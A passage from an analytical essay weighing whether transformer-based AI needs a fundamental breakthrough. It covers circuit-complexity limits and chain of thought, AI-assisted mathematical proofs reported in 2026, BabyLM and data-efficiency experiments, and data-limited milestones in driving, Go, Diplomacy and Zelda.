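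Sutton himself gives a reason to think the obstacles are surmountable. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an adjustment to the standard training procedure. The version he and his colleagues published in 2024 keeps resetting a small number of little-used units to random values so that the network doesn't gradually lose its ability to learn. That is a different problem from losing old knowledge, so the published method doesn't establish that he is right about forgetting. But if he is right, developers might be able to fix forgetting in a transformer by changing the training rule. An ability that is missing only because it needs such a fix is poor support for the claim that a milestone requires a breakthrough beyond the transformer.

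Some of the seven predictions depend on this ability more than others. An AI that advises executives could read the company's files and its own notes each morning, and it isn't clear that frozen weights would limit it much. The driving pupil supports the commenter's argument better, because it must learn a physical skill from a few dozen lessons.

### How much a transformer can compute in one step

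Critics also point out that a transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, however hard the question is. This limits how many consecutive steps of a calculation it can perform per token, and mathematicians can state that limit exactly.

Theorists study this by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns input bits into a single output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its input. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is the number of operations that have to happen one after another. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits of these gates can solve when the depth stays constant as the input length n grows and the number of gates grows no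 faster than some fixed power of n.

Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the central result, that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it has a fixed number of layers, stores its numbers with a precision of about log n bits, and must answer immediately. The proof replaces each operation within a layer with a small circuit of constant depth that does the same thing. The circuits need MAJORITY gates because attention averages up to n numbers. Joining the circuits for one layer gives constant depth, and joining the layers does too, because the number of layers is constant.

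If we assume a constant number of bits of precision, a transformer can't spread its attention evenly over a long enough text. It can then solve only problems in AC⁰, the class for the same circuits without MAJORITY gates. Those circuits provably can't tell whether most of their input bits are 1.

#### A worked example

Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups in a row. Somebody swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 3, then 4 and 5, then 2 and 5, then 2 and 3. Where is the ball?

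A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap produces 2, 4, 4, 5, 2, 3, so the answer is 3. It needs only the previous number and the next swap to write each number. The work per number stays the same however long the list is, and a list of n swaps takes n steps.

A model that has to answer at once must process the whole list within its layers. One natural method is to work out the joint effect of each pair of neighboring swaps in parallel, then combine the results in pairs the same way. Each round roughly halves the number of items, so six swaps take three rounds, 1,000 take ten, and a million take 20. Because the number of layers is fixed, the method fails once a list needs more rounds than the layers can carry out.

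With four cups or fewer, an algebraic shortcut solves the puzzle in constant depth, but nobody has found one for five. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes the general version of the puzzle, composing rearrangements of five objects, as "widely conjectured" to lie outside TC⁰. It also proves that transformers can solve this version by writing out a number of steps proportional to n.

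The limit is real, but this puzzle would reach it only with an extremely long list. A model with 100 layers that used three for each round would have room for 33 rounds, enough for more than eight billion swaps. No context window comes close to holding that list. A model that gets a list of 50 swaps wrong probably fails because training didn't teach it the method, not because of the theorem's limit. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) cites findings from that year that ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed on problems inspired by the theory, and that GPT-4 did worse as problems required deeper chains of calculation. Those failures are broadly consistent with the theory, but a model can fail that way long before it reaches the theoretical limit.

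#### What written steps add

Writing out intermediate steps (chain of thought) helps because each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass through the layers. The table gives the known results for an input of length n, using the survey's version where it improves on earlier work. Some of the results are for an idealized form of attention that averages over only the best-matching tokens.

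| Written steps allowed | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including the cup puzzle; nothing that requires much more than n² time |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time (PTIME) |
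| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

To prove the results for long chains, theorists make the transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard idealized computer, which moves back and forth along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each token the transformer writes records one move. The transformer has no tape, so it works out the current symbol from this record. It adds up the past movements to find the machine's current position, then uses attention, which is well suited to such lookups, to find the symbol the machine last wrote there.

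The same pattern appears in other problems, such as deciding whether a traveler can get from one city to another using a given list of one-way flights. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the version for general networks as an example of a problem that transformers of fixed depth probably can't solve directly. According to the paper's full title, one long chain of thought can be worth exponentially many short ones. If so, a thousand quick guesses are no substitute for working through the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal show that about n² written steps are enough to solve the one-way version.

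#### How firm the limit is

"Probably" is necessary because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than PTIME. If the two were equal, a transformer of fixed depth could in principle solve every problem in PTIME in a single pass. Most theorists would be astonished by this, but other widely held assumptions in the field were undermined in 2026. Genewein and colleagues list AI-generated refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve.

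Recent progress in separating complexity classes also hasn't settled whether TC⁰ is smaller than PTIME. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that an OpenAI model produced, and none of their titles mentions a separation of TC⁰ from the larger classes. In November 2026, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an analog of the P versus NP problem for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow, 2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, and that P versus NP therefore remains "far out of reach for man or machine". One day later, after seeing further results, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far" (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026).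 A proof of P ≠ NP would still not show that TC⁰ is smaller than PTIME.

In practice, the computation that long chains require matters more than the missing proof. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably "intractable in practice", since n² steps on a 10,000-token input means 100 million tokens. Errors can also build up. In talks in 2023, LeCun argued that if a model goes wrong with probability e at each token and can't recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is (1 − e)ⁿ, which is only 37% when e is 0.1% and n is 1,000. But a model that notices a contradiction and goes back has a much better chance, and developers can reward models for doing so.

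Researchers are also trying to give models more steps of computation without having them write more text. In a looped transformer, the same layers process their own output several times before the model produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can carry out any deterministic computation that written steps can, in the same number of rounds. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* includes a similar method, in which the model uses a memory to pass long lists of numbers to itself instead of text.

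So this argument's premise about modest extensions fails, at least in principle. Letting a model write before it answers required no new architecture, and researchers had published the technique before the commenter made the seven predictions.

### Forming new concepts

The student's objection is harder to state mathematically. A model that predicted human text perfectly would write as people do, but on this view it could only rearrange human ideas, whereas scientists sometimes add new ones. According to the argument, rearranging what people knew about breeding and fossils would not have produced the theory of natural selection without a new concept to organize it.

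François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems, makes a related distinction between having a skill and being able to work out something new. His company Ndea, founded in January 2025, combines neural networks with program synthesis, in which software searches for a short program that fits the given examples. In August 2025 he said he had cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, partly because the newest models had begun to adapt to unfamiliar problems.

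Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so, rounding aside, a transformer can produce any text, including text that expresses a new idea. The important questions are how long it would take to come across a good new idea and whether that idea would be recognized.

If a proof depends on ten unusual choices, each of which a model makes 1% of the time, a model that can only submit complete proofs will need about 10²⁰ attempts. If a checker can confirm each choice separately, the model needs only about 100 tries per choice, or 1,000 in all. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful choices more likely next time, and the model drifts away from the human text it started with. Choices in real proofs can rarely be checked this way, because a good first choice may not look good until much later. But the example shows why the limits of imitation need not apply to a model trained on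 results. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes more broadly that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

One of OpenAI's results bears directly on recombination. It concerns how many colors are needed to color every point of an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that the answer was between 4 and 7. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the lower limit to 5 with a network of 1,581 points that can't be colored this way with four colors. OpenAI's proof raised it to 6 by showing that if five colors were enough, there would also have to be a five-coloring of a better-behaved kind, called weak measurable, and then that no such coloring exists. When Gasarch (2026), in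 *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, first heard of the result, he mistakenly assumed that the model had searched for a larger network.

This could be called recombination, since mathematicians had already studied measurable colorings, but Gasarch points out that using the weak measurable kind to reach a conclusion about all colorings is new. He considers the proof a clear case of finding a new approach after search had reached its limits. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) relates a similar judgment about OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the difficulty of approximation. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction.

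The proof of VP ≠ VNP is closer to pure recombination, because people had all the parts but had not put them together this way. Researchers had built a whole program around attacking such problems with algebraic geometry, but Anthropic's proof uses almost none. It relies on a variant of an existing tool from the study of matrix multiplication, an argument about rank, and diagonalization, a very old technique.

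If transformers can only work with known concepts, how much that counts against them depends on how often human scientists invent new ones. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) guesses that 99% of theorems use mathematics that is already known. If he is roughly right, most good mathematicians would fail a test that demanded wholly new concepts. It could still be true that the remaining 1% requires a breakthrough beyond the transformer, but that claim would cover far less than "AI invents new things in science and technology".

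Critics have a better point about how much people contributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude for months on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that the result required extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician and that current AI could not have produced it alone. If Alpöge supplied the new concepts, the proof is not evidence that the model can form such concepts. This objection is weaker for releases like OpenAI's 372 papers in October 2026, because no small group could have supplied the main idea for each paper.

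Philosophers have raised a different objection, that the proofs don't give people any understanding. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible and offer insight. A lack of concepts might explain why a proof is so hard to read, since a good concept usually makes an argument shorter. But the Riemann proof's length, about 60,000 pages, is poor evidence that it lacks concepts. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge admitted that he had made it long on purpose, had joked that it was over 250,000 pages, and expected most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. Nobody knows yet what a shorter version would contain.

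These examples come from mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. They are much weaker evidence about fields in which a new concept takes decades to prove its worth. Someone who thinks present methods can't produce another idea as important as natural selection can accept every proof from 2026 and still point out that no automatic checker could have rewarded Darwin's idea when he proposed it. But this argument depends on the lack of quick tests, so a laboratory that found a quick way to test ideas in biology could weaken it without any change to the transformer.

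### Why a proof about an architecture rarely gives a forecast about a product

The TC⁰ result applies only to a network with fixed weights that reads an input and answers at once. No leading company sells such a network on its own. Their products let a model write at length, run programs, search the web, check its work and start again, and each of these removes an assumption of the proof. For the cup puzzle, a model can write a short program with a loop and run it on a million swaps, so the transformer's depth no longer matters because the program tracks the cups.

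Engineers can use a proof that transformers can't do something much as mathematicians use "barrier" results, which show that a certain technique will never prove a certain statement. Gasarch (2026) recalls these results in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*. The best known concerns P versus NP. Suppose that all programs could consult an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers some fixed type of question. With some oracles P equals NP, and with others it doesn't, so an argument that would work equally well with any oracle can't settle the real question. Researchers learned from this which techniques to stop using, and nobody concluded that P versus NP was unsolvable.

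Theorems showing that transformers can do something are no better as forecasts. A transformer that can write out unlimited intermediate steps can compute anything a computer can, but so can a 1980s home computer with enough memory. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, that the training data contain what is needed, or that anyone can afford to run the result. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating such results to the behavior of trained models is a central challenge for their field.

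A theorem would support the claim that a breakthrough is necessary only if it held for every system that developers could build without one, including combinations nobody has tried. No one has defined that set mathematically. Forecasters must therefore rely on expert judgment about which extensions will work, and experts' judgment of what is out of reach has recently been unreliable even in mathematics. The number of operations needed to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers grows as n to some power ω, and Aaronson had expected that proving ω is greater than 2 would be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4.

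Genewein and colleagues think that progress under the current paradigm might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, and that models may get past a shortage of good human data by training on their own interactions with simulations and the real world. They consider it equally possible that the paradigm will reach its "natural" limits by then. Their reasons on both sides concern computing power, data and the pace of engineering, not the depth of a transformer.

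## Experiments on learning from as little data as a person

The last four of the seven predictions depend on a shortage of data, which researchers can create on purpose. They can train a network as well as they know how on a fixed amount of data, then compare it with a person who learned from about as much. Most of this work concerns language, where data are easiest to count.

### How many words people and models get

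*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that children hear 2 million to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, or 24 million to 84 million by age 12. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the total at about 50 million by age five, more than the 35 million that even the highest rate in the first estimate would give. These counts are rough, but 100 million words is a reasonable round figure for a child entering adolescence.

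Adults vary much more, because some read a lot. Reading for an hour a day at 250 words a minute comes to 5.5 million words a year, or about 270 million in 50 years. Hearing 7 million words a year for 60 years adds 420 million. A billion words is therefore a generous estimate for a well-read person of 60.

Meta trained Llama 2, a model from 2023, on 2 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion. The leading American companies no longer publish such figures, so Qwen3 has to serve as the example. At three words to every four tokens, the ratio works out as follows:

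36 trillion tokens × 0.75 = 27 trillion words

27 trillion ÷ 100 million = 270,000 times a child's total

27 trillion ÷ 1 billion = 27,000 times a well-read adult's total

The first ratio falls within the range of 100,000 to a million that *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) gives for the gap between models and children. But the ratio exaggerates the gap for any single skill, because Qwen3's training text covers 119 languages and dialects, computer code, and specialist knowledge from many professions, and no 12-year-old has learned all that. A fair ratio for learning English alone would be smaller, but nobody knows how much of the other text helps with English.

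### Sight and evolution

The usual objection to this comparison is that children don't learn from words alone. LeCun has often supported it with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, that makes about 115 trillion bytes. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which is about 144 trillion bytes at roughly four bytes per token. By this count, the model has received only about a quarter more data than a four-year-old.

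But bytes are a poor measure of how much anyone can learn. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes and learns very little. Mueller and colleagues also point out that blind children learn language with little difficulty, although research has linked sight to faster learning. So vision probably explains only a small part of the gap in language. It could explain much more of the gap in driving, because a 17-year-old taking a first lesson has already spent years judging distances and predicting where other people will go.

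Evolution's contribution is harder to express as a ratio. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. That is far too little to store the weights of a large model, and only part of it concerns the brain. Evolution could have supplied a very good learning procedure and some helpful starting assumptions, but it can't have passed on knowledge the way pretraining does. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued similarly in the 1960s that children must be born with constraints on which grammars to consider, because they settle on the right one even though the sentences they hear fit endlessly many.

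If Chomsky is right that people have an innate language faculty, the commenter could say that the missing breakthrough is a machine counterpart to it. But one could also treat pretraining as the machine's evolution and count only the data it receives afterwards. A pretrained model can often learn a new task from a handful of examples, so the gap between machines and people can disappear when data is counted this way. The predictions seem to allow this method of counting, since they limit only the data on the skill in question.

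### BabyLM

Since 2023, a group of academic researchers has run BabyLM, a yearly contest to train the best language model on about as many words as a child encounters. One main track allows 10 million words of text and the other 100 million. In the first year the organizers supplied the text; since 2024, entrants have been free to assemble their own.

The most consistently used test is BLiMP, a set of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score about 89%. The table shows the winners on language tasks.

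| Year | Winner | 10 million words | 100 million words | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELC-BERT | 80% | 85% | BLiMP |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT | 81% | 86% | BLiMP |
| 2025 | AMLM-Hard-Decay (10 million), Simple Diffusion (100 million) | 58.3 | 58.4 | Average over a wider set of tasks |

The 2025 scores are lower because the tasks were different. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers also retrained GPT-BERT under that year's rules, and that it scored up to 57.3 with 10 million words and 63.0 with 100 million. The new entries therefore did slightly better than GPT-BERT in the small track and clearly worse in the large one.

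The most surprising result came in 2023, when ELC-BERT scored one point higher than Llama 2, which had trained on about 15,000 times as much text. At least for this kind of grammar, nearly all of Llama 2's data was unnecessary. ELC-BERT is a transformer in which each layer can draw on the output of every earlier layer in adjustable proportions. GPT-BERT is a similar network trained both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones. Both changes are far less significant than the transformer itself.

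But BLiMP covers a small part of what children learn, and the models do much worse on other tests. After training on 100 million words, GPT-BERT scored only 58% on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world on which guessing would score 50%. Bazin and colleagues found that a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019, scored 65% after 10 million words on the constructions that linguists cite in support of Chomsky's argument. It did barely better than chance on forming questions, and more text made no difference. Of the models they reviewed that had trained on 100 million words or fewer, none consistently reached human level on any test of syntax. Charpentier and colleagues describe a separate experiment that tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for instance by saying something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million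 words did much worse than children.

Training on little data also seems to prevent models from learning from examples in their input. Charpentier and colleagues cite a finding that the necessary mechanism develops only after a transformer has processed 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens. If this holds for other training recipes, a transformer trained on only as much language as a child encounters lacks the ability that lets larger models pick up new tasks quickly.

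It is also debatable whether the entrants kept to a child's budget. The corpus is the text available for training, and exposure is the amount of text the model processes, including repeats. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the example of reading a thousand-word article ten times, which is a corpus of one thousand words but an exposure of ten thousand. In the first two years the organizers limited only the corpus, arguing that people also go back over their memories. Bazin and colleagues object that a child hears each sentence once, and that the organizers gave no evidence that remembering a sentence resembles hearing it again. In 2025 the organizers limited exposure to ten times the corpus.

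Counting a model's training words can understate how much data it depends on. Bazin and colleagues note that GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, took a third of its words from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by a language model. That model had trained on far more than 100 million words, and its writing presumably passed some of what it had learned to GPT-BERT.

Two advantages that children have, sight and conversation, have helped the models little so far. In 2024 and 2025 the contest had a track for models that train on captioned images as well as text, and no entry beat the organizers' own baselines. In 2025 entrants could also let a larger model comment on their model's writing. The best entry of this kind averaged 54.4, well below GPT-BERT's 63.0. These results are only weak evidence that such help is useless, because the image track attracted three teams in one year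 and one in the next. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the 2026 contest would add a track on a different question, learning from English, Dutch and Chinese.

### Little text, plenty of computation

University teams can't afford much computing power, so BabyLM's results are little guide to what a large company could do with a small corpus. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied that question in *Pre-training under infinite compute* because the supply of web text grows by only about 3% a year, while the computing power that developers spend on pretraining grows fourfold each year. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, and put no limit on computation.

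They measured progress by data efficiency. A recipe has a data efficiency of 5 if the ordinary recipe would need five times as much text to predict unseen text equally well. They measured prediction by the loss, which is the penalty −log p introduced earlier, averaged over unseen text.

The simplest way to use extra computation is to go through the text repeatedly. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), earlier work found that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text, after which the benefit fades quickly. Kim and colleagues found that with enough passes the loss starts to rise because the network overfits, memorizing particular passages at the expense of patterns that carry over to new ones. Making the network bigger eventually caused overfitting too.

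#### Regularization

Regularization is the general name for measures against overfitting. The most common one, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training, so a weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1 out of habit. Kim and colleagues found that their largest networks needed more than 30 times that. With the right setting, bigger networks always did better, and the loss closely followed

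L(N) = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of weights in billions. Doubling the size of the network roughly halves the first term. The second term, 3.43, is the loss that an infinitely large network would reach with the same text.

Noise can also prevent overfitting. A network adjusts its weights after processing a batch of passages, and a smaller batch gives a noisier estimate of how to adjust them. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that this noise helps. For a model with 1.5 billion weights and a billion tokens of text, cutting the batch from 512 passages to 64 reduced the loss from 3.12 to 2.98 and raised the number of useful passes over the text from 8 to 20. Joining the documents together in new combinations on every pass, along with changes to how the network stores its vocabulary, raised the number of useful passes to 32.

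#### Ensembles and distillation

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Suppose one model gives the correct next token a 90% chance in one passage and 10% in another, and a second model does the reverse. Each has an average penalty of about 1.2. If we average their probabilities, the correct token gets 50% in both passages, and the penalty falls to about 0.7. Averaging helps because the models make different mistakes, even when they differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training text.

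Kim and colleagues estimated a lower floor for an unlimited number of fairly small models (3.27) than for a single model of unlimited size (3.43). Increasing both the size and the number of models gave a data efficiency of 5.17, but this is a limit calculated from fitted curves, and no actual model reached it. They also trained one model to imitate the predictions of an ensemble of eight, a technique called distillation, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of the size.

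In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) reported higher data efficiency with half as much text. They repeatedly raised and lowered the size of the weight adjustments, which drives a model out of one solution and lets it settle into another, and saved a copy each time it settled. Each new copy trained partly on the text and partly on the previous copy's predictions. They then used held-back text to decide how much each copy should count in the final average. After a total of 960 passes over 100 million tokens, the ensemble had a data efficiency of about 12.9 measured by loss, and 16 measured by three sets of test questions. These figures aren't directly comparable with 5.17, because they were measured against a different ordinary recipe.

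A model can improve by imitating a copy that learned from the same text. Mandal and colleagues explain that the text shows only which token came next, whereas the copy's probabilities also show which other tokens would have been nearly as good. This kind of synthetic data lets a model learn more from the original corpus. Synthetic text such as Cosmopedia comes from a model trained on far more text, so it saves data only if we don't count that model's training data.

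#### What the gains amount to

With a data efficiency of 12.9, a model that reads 100 million tokens predicts text about as well as an ordinary model that reads 1.3 billion. Llama 2 read about 1,500 times as many tokens as that ordinary model. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, the ensemble of Mandal and colleagues scored 49%, while guessing would score about 25%. Many 12-year-olds would do better after hearing or reading a similar number of words. A 13-fold improvement reduces a 270,000-fold gap to about 21,000-fold.

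The improvements also seem to be slowing as computation increases. Going from 256 passes to 960 raised the method's data efficiency only from about 12 to 12.9. Large models would also take a long time to train, because small batches require many more adjustments, which must happen one after another. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of distinct text could need more than 20 years of training to get close to its best result. Larger batches shorten training but lose some of the gain in data efficiency.

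Still, all of these researchers used transformers and standard training methods, and a good part of the improvement came from changing settings that others had left at their usual values. Developers had little reason to look for ways to use less data while fresh text was plentiful. The experiments are therefore evidence that present methods can be made more data-efficient. They are much weaker evidence that these methods can match a person, because a factor of 13 is far from what is needed.

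### Predictions four to seven on their own terms

The table compares well-known systems with rough figures for a person. The human figures assume that a professional Go player plays five games a day for 20 years, that a keen Diplomacy player plays two games a week, also for 20 years, and that an Olympiad contestant works through ten problems a day for eight years. British learners who pass their driving test have had, on average, about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice. At 20 miles an hour, that is about 1,300 miles.

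| Milestone | System and its data | A person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Waymo's robot taxis: over 100 million miles without a driver by mid-2025 | 1,300 miles | 75,000 |
| Olympiad | AlphaProof: about 80 million formal problem statements | 29,000 problems | 2,700 |
| Diplomacy | Meta's Cicero: about 125,000 games between people, plus games against itself | 2,100 games | more than 60 |
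| Go | AlphaGo Zero: 4.9 million games against itself | 36,500 games | 130 |

None of these systems meets the commenter's conditions, and no other published system appears to. These systems fall short for different reasons and by very different amounts.

#### Driving

Most of Waymo's mileage doesn't count as lessons, because the cars drove it carrying passengers after they could already drive. But the company has also simulated billions of miles, and its cars use detailed maps and sensors chosen for driving, which the commenter's ban on "domain-specific design" excludes. Their success at driving is therefore not evidence about whether a machine can learn to drive from a teacher.

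A much smaller experiment came closer to the commenter's setup. In 2018 the British company Wayve put a reinforcement learning system in a car with a safety driver, who took over whenever the car began to leave its lane. The system's reward was the distance it covered before the driver stepped in. It learned from scratch to follow a short stretch of quiet road in about 20 minutes. Lane following is perhaps the first hour of a driving course, which also covers junctions, cyclists and other drivers' mistakes. A modern version could start from a model that had learned how objects and people move from general video, and the commenter's wording would allow this as long as nobody had added driving footage.

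#### The Olympiad

AlphaProof reached the silver standard in 2024 together with a separate geometry program, so even 2,700 times a contestant's practice wasn't enough for gold. The language models that reached gold a year later had trained on an undisclosed amount of mathematical text, but openly available collections give an idea of the scale. Kim and colleagues used one of these collections to test their methods, giving a pretrained model extra training in mathematics. They got better results with 4 billion tokens than the usual recipe did with 73 billion, a data efficiency of 17.5.

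A contestant's 29,000 problems, at 500 tokens for each problem and its solution, come to about 15 million tokens. The reduced collection is still about 270 times larger. However, the prediction limits the size of the corpus but not how often a model can use it, so a model could attempt the same 29,000 problems thousands of times each, with a program checking its proofs, and stay within the limit. It is less clear whether problems the model invents would count toward the limit. The commenter included self-play games in the limits for Diplomacy and Go but said nothing similar about mathematics.

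#### Diplomacy

In 2022 Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than once, which is strong but not superhuman. The league's anonymity also removed the reputation condition. Regular players who break a promise may find that nobody trusts them in the next game, but Cicero's opponents did not know that they were facing the same player, or that it was a program. So Cicero failed the commenter's three tests of strength, amount of data, and incentives.

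#### Go

AlphaGo Zero was certainly superhuman, so it missed the milestone only by playing too many games. By the number of games "played by human players", the commenter must have meant the number one player can manage. If the limit covered all players together, AlphaGo Zero would have met the milestone in 2017, because people have played far more than its 4.9 million games of Go. That was six years before the commenter predicted that the milestone wouldn't come without a breakthrough.

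The shortfall, a factor of about 130, is small compared with the gap in language, and researchers have closed a larger one in other games. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero, a system that learns how a game responds to each action and plans by simulating future moves. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari video games, its median score was slightly above that of a human tester. DQN, an influential system from 2015, needed about 500 times as much play to do comparably well. Atari games are much simpler than Go, and matching a tester is easier than beating every professional, but EfficientZero achieved this saving with modest changes to known methods. This fits the commenter's ranking, which gave Go the lowest confidence of the seven.

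A judge would also have to decide what counts as a game. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move, and a new system could learn a great deal from positions it explored but never played. People also read ahead, and we don't count the variations they imagine as games.

### The Zelda exchange

The disagreement between Taylor and Christiano over *Ocarina of Time* is about the same ability, but it has a deadline. Taylor's full rules banned walkthroughs and counted play during both training and the attempt itself toward the 100-hour limit on Zelda games. The system could practice on other games, but it could not rely on serious bugs to skip large parts of *Ocarina of Time* or use rewards designed by people who knew the game well.

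Taylor thought success by 2033 was unlikely, but Christiano expected it. Christiano also made what he called a wild guess that if developers started a serious effort immediately, they would have about a 25% chance of success within two years, and that the chance would rise after that.

*2023 in AI predictions* records that they also disagreed about which part would be hard. Christiano expected that GPT-4 would be reasonably good at working out what to do next if it could see the screen. He was less sure about training a controller to carry out an instruction such as throwing a bomb so that it explodes next to a monster's eye. Taylor thought that kind of short-term control was largely manageable, given the results in fast games like StarCraft. Taylor thought the hard part was planning and solving puzzles in an unfamiliar world, and dividing the game into small problems that a system could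 learn quickly. Earlier successes at *Montezuma's Revenge*, an exploration game, did not impress Taylor, because the programs had tried things at random in each new room until something worked, which took a great deal of play.

The two years ended around the start of 2026. Nobody seems to have made the serious effort that Christiano described, so the 25% estimate remains untested. The closest evidence is probably from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025. It took several hundred hours and needed extra software to help it read the screen, and its training text very likely included walkthroughs. Its success suggests that a language model can keep making progress through a long game, which was one of the things Taylor doubted, but not that it can do so in a game it has never read about.

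### Impossible, or not worth attempting

All four predictions are unresolved, but the lack of success means more where someone had a good reason to try.

In Go, nobody had a reason to train a program on only as many games as a person plays. A program can easily play millions of games against itself, and a company gains nothing by stopping at 36,500. The Zelda challenge is similar. Diplomacy is a mixed case. Games with real conversation are scarce, so Meta would have benefited from needing fewer of them, but it had no reason to stop at the number one person plays.

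Driving is different because every real mile costs money and carries some risk, so companies have had a strong incentive for more than a decade to learn from fewer miles. They have not come close to a teenager's efficiency, which is the best evidence of the four for the commenter's view. It is still imperfect evidence, because a company needs a car that is safer than an average driver, while a learner only has to pass a test. Many of Waymo's miles went into finding rare dangers that a new driver has never met.

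While text was plentiful, developers improved their models by collecting more of it, and universities ran the main experiments on training with about as much language as a child receives. As fresh text runs short, the largest companies have much more reason to pursue data efficiency. If they work on it seriously for several years and the reduction in data needed levels off at a factor of 10 or 20, the claim that something fundamental is missing will look much stronger than it does today. The claim will look weaker if the reduction keeps growing by large factors.

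Few people have put dates on human-level data efficiency. The closest forecasts are the AI Impacts survey's forecast for Go, Sutskever's range of 2030 to 2045 for a system that learns as well as a person, and Taylor and Christiano's opposite predictions about one game. None of these includes a limit on how much data a system may use across a broad range of skills, so even if one comes true, people could still disagree about whether machines learn as efficiently as humans.

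## Scientific discovery: what was forecast and what happened

Unlike the milestones limited by data, scientific discovery is a goal that the best-funded AI companies are trying hard to achieve. In mathematics they have succeeded decades sooner than many researchers expected. The commenter is most confident (80%) in the first prediction on the list, that AI will not invent new things roughly as humans do without a breakthrough. More evidence emerged in 2026 about this prediction than about any of the others.

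Many of the forecasts concern the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million per solution in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), compares such forecasts, including his own, with what happened. The table adds others, including one from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions.

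| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, 2023 | 50% that a language model of 2030 would beat the median professor in one mathematics department at proving five random theorems | Nobody had held the contest, but models had solved much harder problems |
| Elon Musk, November 2023 | Less than three years until AI could "discover new physics, invent new technology" | A physicist working with GPT-6 Astra had posted a quantum theory of gravity, which other physicists dispute |
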